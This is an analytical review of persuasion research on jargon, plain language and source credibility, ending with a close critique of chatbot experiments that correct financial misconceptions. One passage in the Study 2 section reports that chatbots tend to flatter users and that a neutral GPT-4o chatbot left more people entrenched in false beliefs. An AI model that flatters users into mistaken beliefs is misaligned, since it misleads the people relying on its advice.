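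This kind of matching runs into trouble when a complicated event has a simple explanation. An investor might lose half her savings in a confusing year, when interest rates rise, a war starts and some of her shares do well. The true explanation is that half her money was in one company, which went bankrupt. If Lim and Oppenheimer are right, she may find this too simple and prefer an adviser who also blames the war and the interest rates.

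Her preference is at least partly reasonable. An explanation with more causes may account for more of what happened, but it's less likely that all the causes were at work. Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people weigh these two considerations against each other. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three possible causes, each with an independent one-in-five chance of operating.

| Explanation | Chance that it holds | Chance of these events if it holds | Product |
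|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first cause | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.3 | 0.038 |
| All three causes | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.9 | 0.007 |

The three-cause explanation fits the events much better, but the single cause is still about five times more probable. If the causes tend to occur together, as they might in a financial crisis, the longer explanation can be more probable. We don't know whether people reason this way. Lim and Oppenheimer ran several studies to test the trade-off but couldn't interpret the results.

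An adviser could still give the investor a fuller answer without inventing causes. He could show her that the rest of her shares ended the year roughly where they started, so the war and the interest rates can't explain much of the loss. Ruling out those causes makes the explanation longer and also gives her better evidence.

### When matching backfires

Fitting an explanation's difficulty to a listener's knowledge or taste for thinking is a form of personalised matching. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) defines this as aligning some aspect of a proposal, such as its content, source or setting, with some aspect of the person receiving it. Matching an explanation to an event isn't personalised, because the event is the same for everyone. Teeny and colleagues count personalised matching among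 the most reliable ways of making an appeal more persuasive, but they also review cases where it did harm.

One reason, according to Briñol and Petty, is that linking a message to almost any aspect of a person's self, such as her values or identity, makes it more relevant to her, so she examines the evidence more carefully. Strong evidence then persuades her more, and weak evidence persuades her less. Consistent with this, *Affective cognitive matching in persuasion* reports that matching an emotional or factual appeal to the kind of information people tend to process makes it more persuasive, provided that the content is strong.

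Matching might also affect how much people trust their own thoughts. Briñol and Petty describe an experiment in which participants read strong arguments for phosphate detergents and only afterwards learned who had made them. Those told the source was a government consumer agency were more confident in their favourable thoughts, and more persuaded, than those told it was a phosphate manufacturer. Since the information came after the arguments, it couldn't have changed how carefully people read them. If a comfortable level of difficulty gives listeners similar confidence, it would make them surer of whatever they were already thinking, including their objections.

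A match can also look manipulative. In *Triggering the Personalization Backfire Effect*, adverts based on a person's location, or on their name and purchase history, did better than generic ones. But when the researchers raised people's concern about privacy, the adverts that used names and purchase histories did worse than the location-based ones and no better than the generic ones. An explanation pitched at a beginner reveals less about her than an advert that uses her purchase history, so the danger is probably smaller. But she may still resent it if she notices that someone has decided how much she can understand.

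There is a more basic problem with how researchers measure the benefit. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues analysed 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, and their results generally support matching. But most such research compares matched messages with mismatched ones, so an apparent gain from matching may be a loss from mismatching.

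Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching by adding a neutral message. They showed 1,101 American adults a liberal, conservative or politically neutral advert for a fictional charity that worked to reduce crime. Their model estimated that moderate liberals viewed the charity 1.05 standard deviations less favourably after the conservative advert than after the neutral one, but only 0.07 more favourably after the liberal advert. Across most of the political spectrum, the neutral advert did at least as well as the matched one. Without the neutral advert, the data would have shown a neat crossover that a reader could easily have taken as proof that matching helps.

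So even a crossover doesn't show that a speaker needs to match explanations to listeners. In the first invented table of financial advice, matched listeners moved 30 points and mismatched listeners moved 20. A third version, between plain and technical, might move everyone 30.

The comparison with politics isn't exact. An advert can leave politics out, but every explanation has some level of difficulty, so there is no neutral version. The charity adverts were also designed to clash with people's identities, which a hard word doesn't usually do. Talking down to an expert might, because it casts doubt on her standing. If so, a message below the listener's level would provoke resistance, while one above it would only lose some of its effect. This is a guess, but it would explain the asymmetry that Ross and colleagues report.

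Recent work has shifted from whether matching works to which traits are worth matching. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, AI-written messages tailored to personality had a significant effect in the first study for only one combination of trait and topic, conscientiousness and flu vaccination. Briñol, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits*, argue that people's confidence in their traits matters, because traits they are sure of better predict their judgments and behaviour. If the same is true of matching difficulty, two people who both rate their financial knowledge at 5 out of 7 may respond differently to the same technical advice if one is sure of the rating and the other is guessing.

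The listener's existing beliefs may also matter. Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, ask whether the best strategy changes when people hold beliefs that conflict with the message, and say that researchers have seldom addressed this. The gap is important for anyone correcting a misconception, because a listener who is sure that a single good company is safer than a diversified portfolio has to give up that belief, while one with no view only has to understand the explanation.

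## How jargon and plain language change trust in the speaker

An investor who thinks one good company is safer than many will give up that belief only if she trusts her adviser's judgement over her own. The way he talks affects how much she trusts him. Technical language can make him seem both more expert and less kind, so it's hard to say whether it increases or decreases her trust.

### Competence and honesty

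*The continued influence effect and situation models* describes source credibility as a source's perceived willingness and capability to give reliable information. Psychologists usually call willingness "trustworthiness" and capability "expertise". A listener can easily see one without the other. An investor may think that a fund salesman knows his subject well but is hiding the fees, or that her brother-in-law means well but knows nothing about investing. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, however, psychologists often study credibility as if it were one thing.

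Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, describe an experiment by Burgers and colleagues in which participants thought technical experts had more expertise than people who spoke from experience, but trusted both about equally. The technical experts' statements were also more persuasive.

Jargon can push the two in opposite directions. In *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon*, Zimmermann and Jucks (2018) showed 98 people ten forum posts, supposedly by experts, about nutrition myths such as whether coffee affects dementia. Nearly all the readers were current or former university students, and none had studied medicine or nutrition. Each reader saw five posts with Greek and Latin medical terms and a complex sentence, and five with everyday German words and shorter sentences. A jargon post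 might use "antihypertensive" where a plain one used "blood pressure-lowering".

The readers then rated the experts on 15 pairs of adjectives, such as competent and incompetent. The original scale ran from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), but the table reverses it so that a higher number is better.

| Rating of the expert | Posts with jargon | Plain posts |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise (6 items) | 5.18 | 4.81 |
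| Integrity (5 items) | 4.42 | 4.58 |
| Benevolence (4 items) | 4.34 | 4.53 |
| All 15 items | 4.70 | 4.66 |

Experts who used jargon seemed more competent, but less honest and less concerned for others. The effect on expertise was the largest, with a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the wording accounts for) of 0.28, compared with about 0.10 for integrity and 0.09 for benevolence.

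The overall score hides all of this, because the gain and the losses nearly cancel:

$$\frac{6(0.37) - 5(0.16) - 4(0.19)}{15} \approx 0.04$$

Readers rated the information itself almost identically, at 2.97 out of 5 for the posts with jargon and 2.99 for the plain ones. A researcher who asked only how much they trusted the expert would probably have concluded that jargon makes no difference.

An adviser's best choice of words may depend on what his listener doubts. Plain words should help him more if she suspects he is after a commission, while a few technical terms might help if she suspects he is out of his depth.

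### Fitting the audience, or fitting the reader?

Zimmermann and Jucks also varied where the posts supposedly appeared. They told 47 readers that the posts came from a forum where medical professionals talk to each other, and 51 that they came from one where professionals advise the public. Jargon fits the first forum, and plain language fits the second.

| Credibility of the information (1 to 5) | Posts with jargon | Plain posts |
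|---|---|---|
| Professional forum | 3.05 | 2.97 |
| Advisory forum | 2.90 | 3.00 |

Information seemed more credible when its wording suited the forum, but this crossover effect was small. Posts that suited their forum averaged about 0.09 points higher than posts that didn't, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Zimmermann and Jucks used a one-sided test, checking only for a difference in the direction they had predicted, and got a p-value of 0.04. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They found no such crossover in any rating of the experts themselves.

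More importantly, the match was between the post and its stated audience, but the actual readers were all laypeople. A layperson reading a professional forum may think jargon is appropriate among doctors without finding it any easier to follow. To test whether it helps to match an explanation to the reader's own sophistication, Zimmermann and Jucks would have needed doctors among their readers as well.

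The readers also rated the plain posts as much better adapted to the audience (3.49 against 2.70), even in the professional forum, where the audience was supposed to be doctors. This suggests that they kept their own needs in mind. Zimmermann and Jucks think the readers may have been judging how well each post suited everyone who might come across it, including themselves.

They started from communication accommodation theory, which concerns how people adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. Speakers move towards the other person's way of talking to show that they belong together, and away from it to show distance. This suggests a way matching could work that the persuasion models above leave out. Besides helping a beginner understand, plain words may work because she takes them as a sign that the expert cares whether she does. By the same reasoning, an analyst might take technical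 terms as a sign of respect, but this is a guess because nobody like her took part.

Readers also thought that experts in the professional forum had more integrity and benevolence than experts in the advisory forum, whatever words the experts used. Perhaps people put more trust in an expert who isn't trying to convince them of anything.

Thon and Jucks (2017) varied both authors' credentials and their language in online health information. Zimmermann and Jucks cite this earlier experiment as evidence that people with little background knowledge may find technical jargon less credible. They found no such overall effect in their own experiment, possibly because they presented every author as an expert, so plain wording did little to reduce the authors' credibility.

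### Long words and the feeling of ease

Part of the effect of difficult language comes from processing fluency, the feeling of ease while reading or listening, rather than from what the language suggests about the speaker's training or intentions. People often take this ease as a sign of truth. In experiments, they are more likely to believe a statement if it appears in a high-contrast colour, rhymes or is one they have seen before.

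Writers often assume that complicated language makes them more credible. In a survey of 110 Stanford students reported in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006), 86 percent admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. There are good reasons to expect this to work. Intelligent people tend to have larger vocabularies. Readers usually assume that an author writes as simply as the subject allows, so they may conclude from a hard text that the ideas are hard. And someone who has struggled through a difficult page may want to believe that it was worth the trouble.

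Oppenheimer took excerpts from six application essays for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus. For a moderately complex version, he replaced only every third such word. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. Complex words lowered the ratings of both good and bad essays. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain acceptance), the original essays averaged 0.67, the moderately complex ones −0.17 and the most complex ones −2.1.

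Readers may have marked down the complex versions because replacing words with a thesaurus makes prose clumsy. To test this, Oppenheimer did the reverse, replacing words of nine letters or more in a sociology dissertation abstract with short synonyms. In ratings by 85 students, the author of the simplified version scored 4.80 out of 7 for intelligence, against 4.26 for the original, even though clumsy replacements should have lowered the score.

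In another experiment he changed the font but not the words. Students who read an essay in a hard-to-read italic font rated its author's intelligence at 4.04, compared with 4.50 among those who read it in Times New Roman. They weren't blaming the author for the font. The instructions used it too, and the five participants he interviewed afterwards attributed it to the experimenter.

The last experiment had the opposite result. Oppenheimer printed an essay with low toner, which left the text faint and streaky. Students who read this copy rated the author as more intelligent than those who read a clean copy did (5.0 against 4.0). He thinks the first group could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected. If he is right, an adviser might avoid the penalty for difficult language by giving the listener another reason for the difficulty, such as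 "This next part is confusing because the tax rules are." But only 27 students took part, and bad printing is a much more obvious excuse than a difficult subject.

Oppenheimer calls the harm from needless complexity "extremely robust", which is too strong. The main comparison in the admissions experiment gave F(2, 70) = 2.46, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, although the paper reports it as below 0.05. The correlation between complexity and the admission ratings, −0.24, is statistically significant, but the font experiment's result is significant only with a one-sided test. All the samples were small and came from a single university. Still, Oppenheimer varied the difficulty of texts in several ways, and the harder text was always rated lower, except when the difficulty obviously came from low printer toner.

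These results seem to contradict those of Zimmermann and Jucks, whose readers took jargon as a sign of expertise, probably because the two studies used different kinds of difficult words. Doctors use the word "antihypertensive," so it is some evidence of medical training, whereas anyone can find a long synonym in a thesaurus. Zimmermann and Jucks also showed each reader both kinds of post, which may have made the Latin terms look more learned by comparison. Oppenheimer's readers each saw only one version, as a real adviser's clients usually do.

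This complicates the idea, used in the two-curve calculation, that speakers seem more competent the harder their message is to understand. That may be true of a field's vocabulary, but long words and tangled sentences don't seem to help the speaker. The earlier finding that simple wording made scientists seem more intelligent also suggests this.

Oppenheimer also thought experts might react differently from his students. Experts read their field's jargon easily, and they may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. This is the best reason in his paper to think that matching matters, but he didn't test it. The lawyers who preferred to hire the writer of a plain contract are a counterexample, as far as that study can be trusted.

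### Easy texts and misplaced confidence

Readers of an easy text may also trust their own judgement more. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reviews experiments on what researchers call the easiness effect. In the first, which Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues published in 2012, laypeople read arguments for medical claims that were either full of technical terms or had those terms translated into familiar words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own verdict and felt less need to ask an expert. A 2017 study found much the same when it compared real articles written for the public with articles written for specialists.

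The readers confused understanding an argument with being able to check it. Our investor can understand the sentence "Shares always recover within ten years" without knowing whether it's true. The easy and difficult texts were about the same complex question, so the readers needed an expert just as much in either case.

According to Scharrer and colleagues, the effect shrinks when readers learn that a claim is controversial or that its subject is very complicated, but it doesn't disappear. It occurs even when the source is obviously not credible.

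Most early experiments used invented claims so that readers would have no opinions about them. The 2021 experiment instead used claims about climate change. The 43 participants were students of other subjects who strongly believed that humans are the main cause. Each read four short texts. Two gave causes that fit this belief (methane emissions and the clearing of forests), and two gave causes that contradicted it (the sun's cycles and changes in the earth's orbit). In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and abbreviations, and the other used familiar words. The topic written in familiar words varied from student to student. Students rated their agreement with each claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading, and then rated the author's credibility.

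| Text | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change | Author's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the reader's belief, easy | 5.58 | 5.63 | +0.05 | 5.40 |
| Fits the reader's belief, difficult | 5.30 | 4.79 | −0.51 | 3.95 |
| Contradicts it, easy | 2.63 | 3.16 | +0.53 | 3.26 |
| Contradicts it, difficult | 2.88 | 2.95 | +0.07 | 3.02 |

Students rated the writers of easy texts as more credible than the writers of difficult ones (4.33 against 3.49, averaged over all four texts). Nearly all of the difference came from texts that students already agreed with, and for texts that contradicted their belief the gap was not statistically significant (3.26 against 3.02). Students also felt surer of their own judgement after an easy text (4.56 against 3.51) and less inclined to consult an expert (3.88 against 4.86), but again only when the text fitted what they believed. Scharrer and colleagues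 suggest that a contradiction reminds people how little they know, much as a difficult text does.

They draw the same conclusion about agreement, but here the evidence leaves room for doubt. They relied on agreement after reading, but the students' agreement before reading happened to differ slightly between the easy and difficult texts, so the change in agreement is a fairer measure. By that measure, easy wording had an advantage of 0.56 points for texts that fitted the students' beliefs and 0.46 points for texts that contradicted them. The analysis that included both measurements found that easy texts changed agreement more than difficult ones, with no significant sign that this effect depended on the reader's beliefs. With 43 students, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of text.

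So plain wording may move people towards a claim they reject without improving their opinion of the speaker. That helps someone correcting a misconception, but in this experiment the claims that students rejected were the false ones, and plain wording moved students towards those too.

Scharrer and colleagues also point out a weakness in the policy experiment described earlier, in which people who disagreed with a policy judged it less harshly when its description was complex. The whole description was in complex language, so some readers may not have noticed that they disagreed with the policy. In the climate texts, the opening statement and the main claim were always in plain language, and only the supporting explanation varied.

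Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, tested AI-simplified texts in two randomised experiments in South Korea, with 500 people in each. The original texts were manufacturers' descriptions of digital therapeutics, which are medical treatments in the form of software. One treatment was for insomnia and the other for nicotine dependence. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote the descriptions for a reading age of 10 to 11, and three psychiatrists checked that the new versions were accurate.

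People rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading. In the insomnia experiment, it rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with the simplified text, but only from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original. In the nicotine experiment, it rose from 1.30 to 1.55 with the simplified text and from 1.32 to 1.35 with the original. People also found the simplified texts clearer and easier. Those texts also had better paragraphing and emphasis, so the simpler words may not explain all of the difference.

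These experiments measured how well readers felt they understood the text, but not what they learned, whether they believed it, or what they did afterwards. If the easiness effect applies, some readers will also have felt less need to ask a doctor about the product. That would be worrying for a text that a manufacturer wrote, even if every sentence is accurate.

### Obscure words from a respected source

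The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber described the guru effect, in which people read good sense into unclear statements from a source they trust. Suppose a famous investor says, "The market is a mirror with no memory." His admirers may spend an evening working out what he meant and come away impressed, but they would probably dismiss the same words from a stranger.

The guru effect occurs only when people already admire the speaker, so it is narrower than the claim that complexity impresses everyone. Their opinion of the speaker affects how they judge the words, which is the reverse of what happened in the jargon experiments.

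One of Oppenheimer's experiments comes close to a test. He found two English translations of the opening paragraph of Descartes's fourth *Meditation*, one much harder than the other, and gave each to about half of 39 students. He told half the students that the author was Descartes and gave the others no name. The students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

| Author's rated intelligence | Simple translation | Complex translation |
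|---|---|---|
| Attributed to Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Attributing the passage to Descartes raised the author's rating by 1.8 points with the simple translation and 1.6 with the complex one. The complex translation therefore lowered Descartes's rating slightly more than the anonymous author's. If obscurity helped respected authors, his name should have raised the rating more with the complex version. The groups were tiny, however, and the complex translation may just be a worse one.

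*Persuasion and Pragmatics* tested the guru effect in two experiments. A more credible source made people more favourable to messages, but only when the messages left them without a strong opinion either way. The difficulty of the text had no significant effect on their attitudes, so the experiments didn't support the guru effect.

A defender of the guru effect could reply that difficulty is the wrong thing to vary, because the effect should be strongest when a text has no definite meaning and the reader has to supply one. Descartes is hard to read, but a patient reader can find his meaning. That's a fair point, and it also means that the guru effect has little to do with explanations of shares and savings, which usually have a definite meaning.

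Evidence is mixed on the wider prediction that people rely more on the source when a text is hard. Hafer and colleagues found this effect with legal language, but the experiment on Supreme Court decisions found that complex language made cues about the source matter less. In Oppenheimer's experiment, complex language barely changed how much the source mattered.

### When credibility changes beliefs

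Even if the right level of language makes a speaker more credible, the listener may not change her mind. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, measured how much a credible source adds to persuasion by combining 54 data sets from 18 reports. In each, some people read a message from a credible source and others read the same message from a source that wasn't credible. The original researchers measured attitudes right after the message and again an average of about two weeks later.

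The table gives the credible source's advantage in standard deviations. Kumkale and colleagues separated topics people probably already had an opinion on, such as gun control, from topics they probably had no opinion on, such as a fictitious product.

| Audience | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
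| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The speaker's credibility matters most to people who know little about a subject and have no opinion on it, because they have nothing else to judge the message by. Once people have an opinion, the advantage of a credible source falls by more than half, and their level of knowledge no longer makes a significant difference. Two-route theories of persuasion predict that people who are less able to think about a message will always rely more on its source. In this meta-analysis, they did so only when they had no prior opinion.

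Someone with a financial misconception already has an opinion, so the lower two rows of the table apply to her. An adviser or chatbot that corrects her can therefore expect only a modest gain from seeming credible. The figures are somewhat uncertain because Kumkale and colleagues inferred from the topic whether people had a prior attitude, instead of measuring it. They also compared different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the pattern.

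The experiments in the meta-analysis varied credibility by changing who the source was, not the language it used. Naming a different source is a strong manipulation, while jargon gives a much weaker hint about who is speaking. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment by Heinbach and colleagues in which the same invented article about superfoods changed attitudes more when it seemed to come from the website of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a serious German newspaper, than from that of the tabloid *Bild*.

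Three experiments by Ulsperger and colleagues help to show that an author's background affects the credibility of a text much less than it affects how expert the author seems. German-speaking participants read the same short text, which claimed that nature-based measures alone can prevent natural disasters. Only the description of the author changed. In the first experiment, with 203 people, the author was either an academic with a long career in the field or someone who had become interested after a flood in their home town. Readers rated the academic as far more expert, by about 1.86 standard deviations. But they rated the text's credibility at 4.85 out of 7 for the academic and 4.47 for the other author, a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations.

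The second experiment, with 182 people from a broader range of backgrounds, found no effect of expertise. Ulsperger and colleagues suspected that readers were giving the flood survivor credit for experience, so in the third experiment they varied academic credentials and personal experience separately. Credentials made the text more credible, but having lived through a flood didn't.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of what jargon can do. In Zimmermann and Jucks's experiment, jargon raised apparent expertise by a little under half a standard deviation, about 0.46. If credibility rises in proportion to apparent expertise, at the rate in the first of the three experiments, the gain in the credibility of the message is

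$$0.32 \times \frac{0.46}{1.86} \approx 0.08$$

standard deviations. A gain that small would be invisible in most experiments, and the loss in apparent honesty could easily cancel it. The assumption of proportionality may be wrong, and the two teams used different scales. But the estimate does fit the fact that jargon had no overall effect on the credibility of the nutrition posts.

This evidence applies only to lay readers. Ulsperger and colleagues excluded people who rated their own knowledge of the topic highly, Scharrer and colleagues excluded students of geography, biology and related sciences, and Zimmermann and Jucks excluded students of medicine and nutrition. The exclusions made sense because the researchers wanted to know how the public judges experts. But they mean these experiments can only show what happens when a message is above the listener's level, not below it.

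In the meta-analysis, the gain from a credible source also faded, and it faded fastest for the people it had influenced most. Their advantage of 0.75 standard deviations had more than halved by the later measurement. Repeating the message slowed the decline. Among people with no prior attitude, the advantage fell from 0.78 to 0.27 if they met the message once, but only from 0.53 to 0.37 if they met it several times. In some of the studies, another group read the message with no information about its source, and their attitudes slipped by only 0.07 over the same period. So if the investor accepts her adviser's view because he sounds like an expert, she may well return to her old opinion within a few weeks. She is more likely to keep the new one if she remembers his reasons.

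## The chatbot experiments on financial misconceptions

Most of the experiments above used fixed texts, and few of their readers knew the subject well. Ross and colleagues instead had a chatbot argue with people about their own financial beliefs, and in one study they made it talk far above or far below each person's level.

They chose ten common misconceptions. Some are about predicting the market, such as the belief that actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns. Others are about risk, such as the belief that real estate is always a safe investment, or about costs, such as the belief that trading is free when the broker charges no commission. (It isn't, because a buyer still pays slightly more for a share than a seller receives.)

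In all three studies, participants rated their agreement with the ten statements from −100 to 100, without knowing that these were misconceptions. Each person then explained why the statement they agreed with most seemed right to them. For people who got a chatbot, this explanation was the first message of the conversation. Afterwards they rated the statement again, and then the chatbot.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to persuade each participant of the opposite statement, using the participant's own reasoning as well as arguments they had collected from finance professors. The participants were full-time workers in the United States, aged 25 to 65, from the online research panel Prolific.

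When a study starts from each person's strongest belief, some drop in ratings is almost inevitable. Someone who rates a statement at 80 partly on a whim will probably rate it lower next time, whatever happens in between. A study like this needs a comparison group to show how much of the drop comes from the chatbot.

### Study 1: plain language for everyone

In Study 1, each of 239 participants talked with the chatbot about a misconception and, for comparison, about a neutral opinion, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs." Belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in the neutral opinion. Adjusting for how strongly people held each belief at the start gives a smaller difference that is only just significant. Belief in the misconception tended to end up near zero, meaning that people became unsure of it without coming to reject it.

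The change was still there ten days later, although only 114 of 278 people came back for the follow-up. Those who returned were similar to those who didn't in age, education, income and financial literacy.

Participants also rated their own financial sophistication on the seven-step scale. After adjusting for starting beliefs, people who rated themselves below average moved 22.92 points more than those who rated themselves above average. The standard error was 10.43, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 43 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 16.69 points and not significant. The comparison left out everyone who chose "about average", and probably only around one participant in six rated themselves higher than that. In a separate analysis using the whole scale, people moved 6.31 points less for each step up.

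The less sophisticated participants also found the chatbot more convincing and more likable. Ross and colleagues concluded that the same style of argument affected people differently, and they designed Study 3 to test whether tailoring the argument to the listener would eliminate the difference.

That gap may exist because people who know more are harder to persuade, as McGuire's model predicts when everyone understands the message. Or the chatbot's style may have put them off, since its instructions in Study 1 were to use "simple language that an average person will be able to understand". Such language may already be below an analyst's level. Study 1 can't separate these explanations, and the size of the gap matters a great deal for interpreting Study 3.

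### Study 2: a chatbot that stays neutral

Study 2 tested whether people change their minds because the chatbot argues or just because they stop to think. Ross and colleagues randomly assigned 785 recruits to one of four tasks. Some talked with the correcting chatbot from Study 1, and others with a chatbot told to "maintain neutrality" and help them reflect on their belief. The rest either wrote out their reasons for the belief without a chatbot or defined financial terms as a distraction.

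| Task | Change in belief, relative to defining terms | Share who moved at least 5 points deeper into the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting chatbot | −49 | 8% |
| Neutral chatbot | +2 | 28% |
| Writing out reasons | +1 | 20% |
| Defining terms | 0 | 11% |

Only the correcting chatbot changed people's average belief in the misconception, but the neutral one raised what the researchers call entrenchment, the share of people who ended up at least five points more convinced of it, from 10.8 to 27.6 percent.

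A chatbot could entrench many people in the misconception without detectably changing the average. If an extra 17 percent of people each move 15 points deeper into it, the average rises by only about 2.5 points. The measured rise was 2.41 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4o wasn't reliably right about the statements. When the researchers had it rate its agreement with each one five times, its average ratings showed agreement with several of the misconceptions. People who talked with the neutral chatbot might therefore have heard that their mistakes were reasonable. According to Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Eric So, one of the researchers, said at a 2026 MIT conference that an off-the-shelf chatbot does about as much good as a text box, partly because chatbots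 tend to flatter users.

The neutral chatbot wasn't quite "off-the-shelf", though, because its instructions said not to change the person's mind "in any particular direction", and an ordinary chatbot has no such rule. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may be more willing to contradict a user about index funds. Study 2 shows only that a chatbot told to be neutral doesn't correct people.

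The correcting chatbot had a large effect even after allowing for a serious flaw in the analysis. The researchers dropped people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the correcting chatbot's group, where this removed 41 of the remaining 185. If none of those 41 had changed their beliefs, the effect would still be around 38 points.

In Study 2, beliefs fell even without any help. The published coefficients imply that a typical person's belief dropped about 10 points on the second rating after only defining financial terms, compared with about 59 points after talking with the correcting chatbot.

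### Study 3: seven levels of financial language

In Study 3, every chatbot tried to correct the misconception, but the chatbots differed in the level of their language. The matched chatbot was given each person's self-rating and followed the instructions for that rating.

| Step | Self-rated percentile among US investors | Sample phrase | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–14 | "be careful of fees that take your money" | No financial terms, not even "stocks" or "market" |
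| 2 | 15–29 | "putting money in different places" | Almost none |
| 3 | 30–44 | "taking advantage of free money from your employer" | "Mutual fund", "diversification" |
| 4 | 45–54 | "not chasing performance" | "Expense ratio", "volatility" |
| 5 | 55–69 | "tax-loss harvesting to offset gains" | "Market cap", "risk-adjusted returns" |
| 6 | 70–84 | "optimizing along the efficient frontier" | "Sharpe ratio", "factor loadings" |
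| 7 | 85–100 | "managing convexity through options gamma" | "Black-Scholes", "Kelly criterion" |

The steps differ in ideas as well as words. Tax-loss harvesting means selling shares that have lost value to reduce a tax bill, and the efficient frontier is the set of portfolios that offer the most return for each level of risk. A person needs to know a fair amount about investing to see why either matters.

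The below-level chatbot always spoke at step one and the above-level chatbot at step seven. The table shows how far belief in the misconception fell on average.

| Chatbot | Recruited | Kept in the analysis | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-level | 125 | 100 | 25.7 |
| Matched | 222 | 97 | 54.4 |
| Above-level | 130 | 92 | 66.9 |

Arguments below the listener's level moved people 28.65 points less than matched ones (p < 0.001). Arguments above the listener's level moved them 12.53 points more than matched ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.127). Its confidence interval runs from about 4 points less to 29 points more, so there may have been no difference, but above-level arguments could also have been much more persuasive than matched ones.

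The ratings of the chatbots followed a similar pattern. People found the below-level chatbot less convincing, competent and useful than either of the others, and they agreed with it less. The above-level chatbot scored about the same as the matched one on all of these measures. The matched chatbot stood out only in making people feel more intellectually challenged than the other two did.

That's a strange result if the above-level chatbot was really harder to follow, because people usually find difficult things challenging. Perhaps an argument challenges a listener only if she understands enough of it to see how it conflicts with her beliefs, and she doesn't understand talk of options gamma. But then it's hard to see why she would change her mind so much. She might have deferred to a chatbot that sounded like an expert, or asked it to explain, since it was instructed to answer questions.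 The researchers didn't test what anyone understood, so we can't tell.

Ross and colleagues describe their result in two ways. They write in one heading that "More sophisticated LLM responses drive greater correction", but credit "tailoring" in the title of the chart beneath it. If tailoring works, a chatbot should find out who it's talking to, whereas if sophistication is enough, it can give everyone sophisticated explanations.

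### Who got which chatbot

Neither interpretation is well supported yet, because mismatched explanations had to be at least three steps above or below the listener's level. The below-level group therefore included only people at steps four to seven, and the above-level group included only people at steps one to four.

Less sophisticated people changed their beliefs more in Study 1, so the make-up of the groups alone could make the above-level chatbot look more persuasive and the below-level one less persuasive. The published regressions adjust for people's starting beliefs but not for their sophistication.

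The size of the bias depends on who was in the matched group, which Ross and colleagues don't report. Suppose that half of the group was less sophisticated and half was more, and that the 22.92-point gap from Study 1 carries over. Each mismatched group would then differ from the matched group by about 11 points just because of its members:

$$\frac{22.92}{2} \approx 11.5$$

That is nearly all of the 12.53-point gain for above-level arguments and 40 percent of the 28.65-point loss for below-level ones. The other analysis in Study 1 produces a similar estimate. If people were spread evenly over the seven steps, the average listener would be at step 2.5 in the above-level group, 4 in the matched group and 5.5 in the below-level group. At 6.31 points per step, the 1.5-step difference between the matched group and each of the others comes to about 9.5 points.

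By these rough estimates, the gain from above-level explanations nearly disappears. A loss of about 17 points from below-level explanations remains, but its standard error is about 9 once the uncertainty in both numbers is combined, so it is borderline statistically significant. If three quarters of the matched group were less sophisticated, which is plausible given how few people in Study 1 called themselves above average, the remaining loss would be only about 11 points and could easily be due to chance.

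The same assumptions allow a guess at the crossover table that would test the matching claim. For a less sophisticated person, the matched version is the simple one and the above-level version is the complex one. For a more sophisticated person, the below-level version is simple and the matched version is complex. With an evenly split matched group, the estimated falls in belief are:

| Listeners | Simple version | Complex version |
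|---|---|---|
| Less sophisticated | 66 | 67 |
| More sophisticated | 26 | 43 |

Less sophisticated users do equally well with either version, and more sophisticated users do better with the complex one. This is the pattern the floor claim predicts, not a crossover. If the claim is right, a chatbot that doesn't know its user should err on the side of complexity.

How strongly the evidence supports that conclusion depends on D, the gap borrowed from Study 1 between less and more sophisticated people in how far they move when given a matched message. If the matched group is evenly split, a crossover appears only when D is between about 25 and 57 points. Below 25, the complex version does better for both groups, and above 57, the simple version does.

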